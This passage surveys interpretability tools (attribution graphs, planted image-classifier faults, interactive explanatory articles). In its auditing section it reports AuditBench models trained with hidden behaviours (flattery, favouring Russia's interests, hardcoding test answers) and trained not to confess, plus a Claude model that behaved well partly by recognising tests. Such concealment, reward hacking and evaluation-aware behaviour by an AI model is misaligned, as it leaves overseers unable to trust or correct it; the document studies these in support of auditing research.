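Next, a researcher reduces the graph further by hand, combining features that play a similar role into a named supernode. For example, one prompt has the model complete the acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but combining them loses little because only the word's first letter matters here and all three influence the same later nodes.

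Other groups depend more on judgement. The researchers group features by the text that activates them, by the tokens they promote or by their connections, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Both methods give the same answer, so the output doesn't show which one the model used.

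Lindsey and colleagues read the examples for the features in the graph and grouped the features. "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin" features. On a second path, "capital" features promote "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin" features. The graph therefore contains the two-step route through Texas, but it also has direct edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin", so the model seems to use the shortcut as well.

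After settling on the labels and groups, the researchers tested the graph on the original model. To suppress a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their original activations. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

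A second experiment replaced the intermediate step. The researchers made a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". Some other replacements, all places that are not US states, needed a stronger intervention.

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

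The swaps are good evidence that the "Texas" features can determine which capital the model names. But they push the features well outside their usual range, so they don't show how much the ordinary answer depends on those features and how much on the shortcut.

### What each part of the viewer is for

Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graph data "not particularly useful on its own" and regard the interface as one of their main contributions. The version in circuit-tracer has four panes.

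The largest pane shows the whole pruned graph, with each node above its token and later layers higher up. In many graphs, the column above the last token has nodes in every layer, while earlier columns have them only near the bottom. This suggests that the model collects information from earlier tokens in its first layers and does the rest of the computation at the last token. In the Haiku graphs, a node's height instead shows the length of the longest path to it from the input. This makes chains easier to follow, but readers can no longer tell a node's layer from its position.

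Showing every edge at once would cover the page, so a second pane lists the nodes that most influence the selected node and those it most influences. A user can click through the list to trace a path backwards from the answer.

A third pane shows the selected feature's text examples and the tokens it promotes, and lets the user label it. Loading these details on demand makes sense because a graph can have hundreds of features, each with its own page of evidence.

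In the last pane, users collect their pinned nodes, group them into supernodes and see the edges between them. Without this pane, they would have to remember every earlier step of a path while exploring the next. The URL stores the pinned nodes and groups, so a colleague can open the same view and a researcher can extract the groups for an experiment.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained user can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. They also warn that the interface takes some time to learn.

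### How a partial account becomes a tidy story

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, so readers see a much higher success rate than the researchers did.

The researchers also tagged nodes they found interesting in these examples so that an extra round of pruning would keep them. Their simplified diagrams then omit features they consider "boring", such as those that only indicate that a prompt is about maths. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour such diagrams explain. A completeness of 0.70 therefore applies to a pruned 55-node graph, not to a six-box drawing of it.

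The label on a box can make the features inside seem more alike than they are. In a graph for the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the researchers grouped several features under the label Michael Jordan and other celebrities. One of them belongs there because of what it does on this prompt, but it responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan, which a reader who sees only the label would not expect.

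Labels can also be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found many mistakes in labels based on text examples alone. They had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detected additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Most subjects don't allow such a complete check.

Even the choice of transcoder can make a graph simpler. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer has a path of seven Copenhagen features. A graph made with a cross-layer transcoder reduces them to features in the first layer, which is much easier to read. But the longer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph hides it.

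Interventions are the main protection against these errors, but some are weak tests. The researchers kept attention frozen during the interventions, so the direct effect of one feature on the next was almost certain to match the graph. Effects further along the path are more informative, especially changes in the model's answer. The researchers also typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

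In a broader test across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, which gives some reassurance about the graph's accuracy. The researchers also compared the corrected replacement model with the original. Changing one feature had fairly similar effects in both models one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers, so short paths are more trustworthy than long ones.

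An addition problem shows how a successful intervention can lead to an explanation that is too neat. Given 36 + 59, Haiku outputs 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it output 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model output 91.

Some causes don't appear in the graph. By default, the graph includes only active features, but a model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. If a step is missing from a graph, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model did not take it. Lindsey and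 colleagues likewise conclude that in a safety audit, their method could easily miss the computation that matters.

A viewer could make these gaps harder to overlook by showing the completeness score next to every simplified diagram and drawing the discarded influence as a grey box sized in proportion to its share.

### Public tools and replications

Anthropic announced the release of the circuit-tracer library on 29 May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the company's fellowship programme, and Neuronpedia hosts the viewer. Users can type a prompt and get a graph within seconds (Lin, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, 2025), or upload graphs made with other software. By mid-June they had generated almost 5,000 graphs.

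Neuronpedia also introduced shorter automatic labels, partly because graphs have little room for text. An older method described one feature as "citation numbers". The new method uses the tokens that follow the feature's strongest activations to produce the label "say 8". This label is more useful to someone tracing a path towards an answer.

Several groups have reimplemented the method. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that EleutherAI wrote a separate library and Goodfire built its own version. These efforts reproduced many of the original findings, mostly in small models. The Dallas graph for Gemma-2 2B, for example, has both the Texas step and the shortcut. According to the review, error nodes often block the paths researchers most want to follow.

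Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses a task that other researchers had already analysed in GPT-2. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. Goodfire found features that promote larger numbers, many of them active only for a narrow range of starting years. It also found one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for this task. These findings differed somewhat from the earlier analysis, and the joint review suggests that the narrow features result from how sparse transcoders learn.

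For addition, other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs show a collection of features for particular combinations of digits. Graphs from many related prompts, or a different way of dividing up the computation, would be a better test of which description is closer to the model than a second transcoder of the same kind. Getting the same graph from that transcoder can't show which is closer.

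Later work has extended the tools. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, and human experts derived the final circuit from each graph. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers a simpler viewer that lets users intervene on a whole group of features at once. *Cross-Layer TopK* lets layers share a total of 360 active features per token instead of giving each layer a fixed quota. Across 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by only 0.008.

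### Bringing attention into the graph

With frozen attention, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In the Aunt Sally example of induction, the graph for Haiku has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but leaves out the match between the two uses of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this omission made their graphs essentially useless.

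One solution is to replace the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits attention into many units, only a few of which are active at a time, much as a transcoder does for an MLP. Combining these units with transcoders in a two-layer model produced a clear graph of induction, although the model was too limited to show much else.

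The research group OpenMOSS has since built complete replacement models that cover attention and MLPs. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in April that Neuronpedia could generate graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt. Attention units appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. When the user selects a triangle, the viewer lists the features that most influenced which token it attended to, singly and in pairs. The user can therefore continue through an attention step where tracing would have stopped in the 2025 graphs, but must learn another kind of node.

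Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Across ten pruned graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution took on average 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than in the ordinary model. However, the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

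### No user study so far

There appears to be no published user study of a viewer for attribution graphs. Hanna and colleagues support circuit-tracer with two worked examples, and Lindsey and colleagues' reading times come from their own experience. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, say that all earlier circuit tracing relied on ad hoc human interpretation, which they aim to automate. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, come closest to a comparison with people. They found a language model's supernodes as interpretable as human annotators', but they used automated measures and did not test whether either kind of supernode helps a reader.

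Researchers could show one group of people an attribution graph and another group a plain list of the most influential features, then ask both what the model will answer after a particular supernode is suppressed. The interventions already provide the correct answers. Researchers could also have several people annotate the same graph separately to see how much the interpretation depends on the annotator.

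## Finding a fault with the help of visualizations

People who do well at the prediction task may still be unable to find out what is wrong with a network. Engineers often turn to a display because they suspect a fault that the test results don't show. Measuring whether the display helps is hard because nobody knows the right answer in advance. To avoid this problem, some researchers have planted faults and asked other people to find them.

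### Twelve planted faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Each fault connects a visible trigger to a wrong label. Four triggers are small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network label the image "bullfrog". Four are styles that cover the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, which leads to the label "ice cream". The other four are ordinary objects in the photograph, such as a fork, which may lead to the label "cicada".

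To plant the fork fault, the researchers chose training images that already contained a fork, about one in 1,500 of the total, and relabelled them "cicada". They then trained the network for two more passes through the data. With all the faults in place, its accuracy on ordinary images was only 2.9 percentage points lower, so a test set without the triggers would give little warning.

The researchers then used nine tools to produce images meant to reveal each trigger. With each tool, they made 100 images per fault and kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective. Participants used these ten images to choose the trigger from eight options. Each tool had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine tools.

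Four of the tools are versions of feature visualization. Each draws either the wrong class or ten inner units that contribute to it, using either the Fourier method from 2017 or a small image-generating network (CPPN). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four faults of each type. Guessing would give 12.5%.

| Tool | What its images show | Pasted picture | Style | Object | All 12 |
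|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | A trigger reconstructed by optimization, with penalties on its size | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, inner units | Feature visualizations of inner units | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, class | Feature visualizations of the wrong class | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, inner units | Inner units, drawn by a small network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, class | The wrong class, drawn by a small network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
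| Adversarial patch | A patch optimized to cause the wrong answer | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | Such a patch, drawn by an adjusted image generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | Such patches, drawn by a retrained image generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | Real images that the network processes much like such patches | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine | Ninety images | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

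With the best single tool, people chose the right answer 47% of the time. This means they knew the answer about 39% of the time, assuming they otherwise guessed at random among the eight options. The group that saw all nine sets of images scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Using several tools still protects against the failure of any one of them. With RFLA-Gen's images, only 1% of people identified the fork, far fewer than would by guessing, so the images must have led people to a wrong option. With RFLA-Perturb's images, 98% identified it. An engineer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the two sets to trust, but 88% of the people who saw the images from all the tools chose the fork.

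The three tools that did best overall worked especially well for object triggers. A likely reason is that image generators are good at drawing recognisable objects. Object triggers were nonetheless the weakest faults, changing the network's answer only 31–43% of the time, compared with 92–98% for the pasted pictures.

Every tool generally failed on styles, and people who saw all 90 images did worse than chance. Four of the tools produce small patches, which are a poor way to show a style that covers the whole image. TABOR had the highest average for styles, perhaps because the researchers had adapted it to cover the whole image for these faults.

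### How much the picture itself contributes

The two class visualizations differ almost only in how they draw images. They visualize the same network and the same class with the same number of images, but people scored 12% with the Fourier method and 37% with the small network. The choice of what to draw also mattered, since people scored only 24% when the small network drew inner units instead of the class.

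The experiment is less useful for designing an interface, because every group saw a plain set of images, and Casper and colleagues did not vary captions or layout. The list of options also made the task easier than real debugging. A person who sees vague metal prongs may pick "fork" from a list of eight but not think of it without the list. The researchers add that planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, so real ones may be harder to find.

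The study also replaced the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the tool. These figures are not directly comparable with the share of people who were right. But CLIP's confidence was lowest for images from RFLA-Perturb, the tool that helped people most, so a designer who relied on CLIP to choose a tool would have rejected it.

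SNAFUE leaves less work for the person reading the display, who only has to notice what ten images have in common. To find these images, it first generates ten patches that cause a chosen wrong answer, then searches 265,457 real images for those with the most similar activations near the end of the network. It tests the 300 closest and keeps the ten that are most effective at causing the wrong answer.

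In a ResNet-18 with no planted faults, this search found that a cat can make the network mistake an envelope for a carton, and that a young child can make it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. It also found working images for all nine known attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers, including three that researchers had discovered by reading activation atlases. In most cases, the images resembled those from the original attacks. A search can therefore do much of what the atlas's readers did by eye. Describing what the images have in common is harder to automate. When the researchers combined an image-captioning model with ChatGPT, it identified the cats and the children but mostly missed what the black-and-white objects had in common.

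### What the competition improved

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report the results of an open contest on the same network. Entrants had to beat the 49% record with a new method. They could also try to identify four secret object triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

Yun and colleagues set a new record with a modified RFLA-Gen and also identified all four secret triggers. Their version takes into account how the faulty network's predictions differ from those of a clean one. Only one other entry found all four, and it used no pictures. This was Nicolson's TextCAVs, which produces a list of words in four steps:

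1. A language model suggests words related to each ImageNet class.
2. A layer trained on CLIP's representations converts each word into a direction in the network's activations.
3. The program measures how sensitive the score for the wrong class is to that direction.
4. It repeats the measurement on a clean network and ranks the words by the difference.

The last step filters out words that any classifier would associate with the class. It also requires a clean network for comparison, and an engineer looking for a fault that arose naturally may find that the older version has the same fault.

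MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* reports that TextCAVs came third of four in the contest to help crowdworkers. The word lists were apparently more useful to their designer than to people seeing them for the first time, but the two results aren't strictly comparable because the crowdworkers' questions also covered pasted pictures and styles.

Fluent captions can also make a failure hard to notice. Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) generated captions as well as images. The caption for the donut fault describes three donuts in a bag. The caption for the apple fault misses the trigger and describes someone holding a blue and green object, with nothing in the wording to indicate the mistake.

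After the contest, people could identify each pasted picture and object with the help of at least one method, but style triggers were still hard to identify. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be unable to depict these triggers, or that crowdworkers may be unable to recognise them.

### Heatmaps and misplaced trust

Many engineers rely on heatmaps that show which parts of an input influenced the answer. Heatmaps can only explain inputs the engineer already has, so they cannot reveal a trigger that is missing from the data. Casper and colleagues tested 16 heatmap tools on an easier task, using 100 images that all contained a trigger, and measured how well each map matched the trigger's position. Most tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently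 did better.

This agrees with earlier tests by Adebayo and colleagues, including one on whether such maps help people identify simple bugs. However, the new test compared the maps with a known position and had no human readers, so it doesn't show what an engineer would have concluded from them.

Evidence about practitioners suggests that many would have trusted the maps too much. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists over-trusted explanations, especially those from widely used tools. It adds that people tend to take at face value the charts from SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Someone who has spent months building a model may also accept an explanation because it matches what they already believed. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022)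 also reports that data scientists misuse and over-rely on tools like SHAP, though the two reviews may draw on the same study.

Two of the 16 tools were versions of SHAP, and neither did better on average than the edge detector. SHAP explains a model's output in terms of its inputs, not its internal units, but nothing suggests that users would be more cautious with a visualization of a neuron.

### Searching language models for hidden behaviour

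Researchers can make a language model's fault harder to find by training the model to conceal it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, human teams looked for a hidden objective that a model had learned in earlier training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams are too few to show how much each tool helped. The teams also can't repeat the search once they know the answer.

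Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents describing it. The researchers then trained them not to confess. They report that the models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger of two training methods.

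The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran each of 13 configurations 16 times on every model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran the audited model on all of them and returned the results to the agent. The best of these tools gave the audited model raw text to continue instead of chat messages, and raised the success rate to 58.0%.

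Tools that read or changed the model's internals did less well. On models trained with documents and the weaker anti-confession method, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty was the most harmful, with 22.3% success overall, because it often made the model confess to faults it didn't have, which misled the agent.

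Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but made a clear difference in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. On the version trained with documents and the weaker anti-confession method, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a list of active features. The list included features for AI governance and regulation, so the agent knew what to ask about. With the best prompting tools, however, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs.

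A tool can also provide good evidence that the agent fails to use. For models that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, the feature list pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never used it, and that version brought no improvement over chat. The same sampling technique with automatically generated prompts produced the 58.0%, so how a tool collects and delivers evidence can matter as much as the technique. Some of the gain must come from having more evidence as well as from presenting it better.

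These results come from an AI agent reading lists of text, so they don't show what people would find with the same information on a well-designed page. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of their tools. The experiment also left out methods that compare a model before and after further training. The researchers cite work by Minder and colleagues where an agent given such a comparison identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* has since applied two comparisons of this kind to AuditBench, one using the models' weights and the other only their predictions.

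### The dispute over practical tests

Researchers disagree about how much weight such tests deserve. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers easily fool themselves unless they test their methods on practical tasks. A good task stands in for a larger goal, and success on it should make researchers more confident that they are approaching that goal.

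The team draws on its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. At first it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how much was enough, or for what purpose. Practical tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false.

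The main success story in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Nanda stresses that the method was simple. The researchers found the direction without a detailed map of the model, by taking the difference in activations between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user.

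The DeepMind team, led by Nanda, follows its curiosity for about two weeks and then looks for an objective task to check what it has found. Nanda considers sparse autoencoders good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept that researchers already have in mind. AuditBench only partly supports the claim about unexpected explanations, because the features rarely helped the agent even though it did not know what it was looking for.

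Bau (2025) replies in *In Defense of Curiosity* with the example of Galileo, who had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky and could not have guessed that he would see moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks that AI raises similarly important questions, such as what thinking is, and that researchers should pursue them even without a practical use. Replying to a reader, he agreed that Galileo's curiosity had a purpose, since Galileo was already interested in whether the Earth moves around the Sun.

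Others worry about how practical tests would affect the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that research would survive because it beat a simple baseline, whether or not it produced understanding. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* largely supports DeepMind's approach but warns that the more researchers optimize for a stand-in task, the more likely that task is to diverge from the real goal.

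Planted faults have a related limit, because a benchmark can contain only faults that someone has already thought of. Nobody would have written a test for the cutoff at 1986 that researchers found while exploring the line-width attention head. This is a good argument for displays that let people explore freely. The example of Galileo is a weaker argument, because people remember only the curious observations that paid off.

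The case for using visualizations to find faults would be stronger with a list of real faults that people first noticed in a display and then confirmed. In 2023, Casper and colleagues could cite comparatively few examples of interpretability tools revealing a previously unknown bug.

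## Writing an interactive article that explains a network

An interactive article explains a network in ordinary prose and lets readers change the figures as they read. Newcomers to neural networks need that explanation, whereas a researcher looking for a fault may spend hours with a display and work out alone what it means.

### A reader who checks the author's claims

Victor's *Explorable Explanations* (2011) is the best-known description of the interactive article. According to the website Red Blob Games, Alan Kay's team had already described an "active essay" in 2009, which combines prose with pieces of code and running simulations.

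Victor complains that a reader who doubts a printed number can't do much about it. One of his examples analyses a California proposal to add $18 to each car's annual registration and spend the money on state parks. The reader can change the fee or the price of admission, and the sentences that follow change too, including the one about whether the parks would have to close part-time. Another example lets the reader adjust the two settings of a digital audio filter from a textbook. The reader discovers that the filter becomes unstable at some settings, and that the textbook's formula for one of them is only an approximation.

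Victor also expects the text to make sense to someone who never touches the controls. He expects the author to guide the reader, so he would not count a figure full of sliders with an invitation to experiment as an explanation.

In a 2024 postscript, he observes that people now use his term for almost any article with interactive pictures, and that nearly all of them are educational. He had meant arguments whose facts, assumptions and calculations readers can edit, so that someone who disagrees can change the model and see what follows. An article claiming that a unit detects curves would come close to this if readers could draw their own shapes and see the unit's activation.

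### Distill and its successors

The machine-learning journal Distill, which published *Feature Visualization* and the activation atlases, tried to give interactive articles academic standing. Its editors believed that researchers wrote few of them because universities and employers did not count them as publications.

Distill (2018) explains that the journal reviewed each article publicly in its own repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, where readers could follow the exchange with reviewers and see how the text had changed. Few researchers had the design skills for this kind of article, so the editors coached them, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. By August 2018 the journal had published 12 papers and attracted over a million readers. The work sometimes helped the author as well. While building an interactive diagram about momentum, a method for speeding up training, Gabriel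 Goh found gaps in the explanation it was meant to illustrate.

In July 2021 Distill's editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. They were volunteers, and several had burned out. They had coached authors closely and then had to decide whether to reject their articles. They had also stopped believing in the original plan. According to Distill (2021), open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones ignored them even in a journal. The main obstacles were the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skill that the articles required. The editors recommended that most authors publish on their own websites.

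Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Circuit Tracing* appeared. Self-publishing avoids a slow review, but it also gives up an independent editor who could reject the article. *Living Papers*, which describes a toolkit for writing interactive papers, mentions the VISxAI workshop as another academic venue.

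Newer teaching tools are often standalone websites. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) presents one for people without a technical background, with animations of how a language model generates text and learns during training. The paper also lists Build An LLM, a 2026 site that guides users through training their own model.

### Choosing what the reader should discover

TensorFlow Playground, a web tool from Google, lets people train a small network on points in a plane. One of its datasets is a cluster of points from one class surrounded by a ring of points from another. Users can add neurons and layers, start training and watch the boundary between the classes move.

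The tool has many controls, but an article built around it should concentrate on one relation. A good candidate is that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least three neurons to draw a closed boundary around the cluster. With only two, the first neuron's activation stays constant along some line through the cluster. Along that line, the second neuron's activation can only rise or only fall, and so can the output, which is a weighted sum of the two. The output therefore can't change from "ring" to "cluster" and back to "ring".

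Three neurons are enough. They can use the directions from the superposition example, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each followed by ReLU.

| Point | Where it lies | Three activations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | centre of the cluster | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | edge of the cluster | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | ring | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | ring | 0, 1.74, 0 | 1.74 |
| (−2, 0) | ring | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |

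If the network outputs "ring" whenever the sum exceeds 1.5, it classifies every point correctly, and the boundary is a hexagon. An author who has chosen to explain this relation can remove the controls for everything else, such as the learning rate and the number of layers.

### A model small enough to run live

Readers can experiment freely with a figure only if it responds quickly, which usually means running a small model in their browser. *GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) does this for generative adversarial networks, which consist of a generator that produces fake data and a discriminator that tries to tell the fakes from real examples. Such networks are best known for generating pictures, but GAN Lab trains one on points in a plane. If the real points form a ring, the user can watch the fake ones gradually spread into a ring too. Kahng and colleagues avoided higher-dimensional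 data because they would have had to project it onto the page, and beginners would then have had to understand projection as well.

Each of these tools gives up something to stay fast.

| Tool | What the reader explores | What the reader can change | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Playground | A small network learning to separate points | Its structure and training settings | Realistic data |
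| GAN Lab | Two small networks learning together | The training settings | Realistic data |
| CNN Explainer | A trained image classifier | The photograph | Training |
| AnimatedLLM | Recorded results from real language models | The choice of prepared text | The reader's own text |

Wang and colleagues suspect that people who learn from examples using points in a plane may struggle to apply the ideas to realistic data. Their CNN Explainer accepts real photographs, but they left out training because it would have needed a large download and run slowly in a browser. If a language model is too big to run in the browser, recorded results are a reasonable compromise, provided the author says they are recordings.

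### Guiding the reader through the figure

Readers need to know which part of a figure a sentence describes. In CNN Explainer, pointing at either a number in the softmax formula or the circle that stands for the same score highlights the other. Clicking a layer's name scrolls to the part of the accompanying article that explains it. In an article about the ring, pointing at the words "second neuron" could highlight that neuron's line in the plane.

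Readers take in detail more easily when it arrives in stages. CNN Explainer opens with all the activation maps. If the user clicks on one in a convolutional layer, the distant layers fade and an animation shows the grid of weights sliding across the input. Another click shows the arithmetic at a single position, with the network's real numbers. GAN Lab similarly lets users step through training at several levels of detail.

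The opening state needs the most care because many readers will see nothing else. Victor's page on the parks opens with the actual $18 proposal, so readers who change nothing still get a complete analysis. The ring article could open with two neurons and a visible gap in the boundary, with a note beside it that a third neuron would close the gap. It should also start from fixed weights that the author has tested, since training from random weights may fail to find the hexagon and mislead the reader.

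Alternatively, the author can hold that sentence back and ask the reader to guess how many neurons are needed before showing the button that adds one. People sometimes make such predictions unprompted. One student using CNN Explainer switched to a photograph of a red pepper, expecting high values in the red channel, and found them. Wang and colleagues suggest that future tools could include short quizzes.

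### Sixteen students with CNN Explainer

That student was one of 16 whom Wang and colleagues watched, one at a time, over video calls. Each session lasted about 50 minutes and began with a five-minute overview of convolutional networks and a three-minute tutorial on the tool. The students then explored freely, saying what they were thinking, and afterward rated the tool on a seven-point scale. Every average rating was above 6 except the one for ease of understanding, and the animations scored highest.

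The students' experience complicates that last rating. The sliding grid caught their attention, but they reported understanding convolution only after they had read the notes or opened the arithmetic. One said that the animation alone was not enough. Students who knew less about these networks needed more guidance, and one didn't know where to click at first. Others could follow a calculation but didn't see why a network would do it, such as keeping only the largest value in each window.

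This is useful evidence about usability, but it shows very little about learning, because the students took no test before or after and no comparison group used a textbook or a video. The students had also volunteered because they wanted to learn the subject, and 14 of the 16 were graduate students. Wang and colleagues call for quantitative studies of what people learn.

### What an interactive article costs

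The most obvious drawback of an interactive article is the time it takes to write. For some early Distill articles, the editors spent about as much work coaching the author as it takes to write a short article, in addition to the author's own time. The extra work may not improve the explanation. *Why Change My Design* (Lo, Cao and colleagues, 2023), for example, found no significant difference between explorable and conventional explanations of misleading charts.

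Many readers never use an article's interactive features. Some Distill articles linked to notebooks, web pages of runnable code that reproduced the figures, and about 3% of readers opened one. Controls inside an article get more use, but not always much more. Logs from a 2018 interactive guide to dimensionality reduction show that 76% of desktop readers reached the end, where buttons revealed the details of different algorithms. Of the readers who got that far, 41% on desktop and 62% on phones never pressed a button. Many readers also left the guide's slider alone, and many others dragged it straight to the opposite end, so a simple switch would probably have worked as well. Readers were more willing to use a control when it was central to the story. In an article about musical rhythm, 75% of desktop readers tried the large rhythm wheels and 54% tried the links in the text that played the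 same sounds.

An author should therefore never put an essential point behind a click. The controls can reveal further cases and checks for readers who want them.

Interactive figures can also break within a few years as browsers and code libraries change, while a printed diagram remains readable. A figure that sends text to a live model stops working if the server shuts down. AnimatedLLM avoids this second problem by storing its results in files that an ordinary web server can deliver. For further protection, authors can keep a static picture of each figure and an archived copy of the whole page.

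Interaction can also make a weak claim look well tested, because the author chooses the examples and the range of every slider. If the slider for Victor's audio filter had stopped before the unstable region, readers could have explored it thoroughly and concluded that the filter always works. Prepared prompts have the same problem. Kasner and Dušek selected theirs by hand to be interesting for teaching, which suits a demonstration of how text generation works but would be poor support for a claim about how models usually behave. An article that makes such a claim should include randomly chosen examples and at least one failure, and let readers try their own inputs. One of the CNN Explainer students looked for difficult photographs and found one of a pizza topped with bell pepper. The network gave "bell pepper" a probability of 0.71 and "ladybug" 0.2, and the student concluded that the network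 was not robust.

### Explorable explanations written by AI

Language models can now write a working interactive explanation from a short request, which could remove much of the programming. An author who generates several versions needs a way to choose between them. *Evaluating Interactivity* (Wang, Wang and Wen, 2026) proposes an automatic score called EE-Eval, which treats each explanation as a set of states connected by the user's actions. A page about a sorting algorithm might have the states "ready", "running", "paused" and "finished", with buttons that lead from one to the next. A language model extracts this structure from the page's code, and a program compares it with a reference structure for the same topic.

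One component of the score compares the number of states:

1 − |states in the page − states in the reference| / (the larger of the two)

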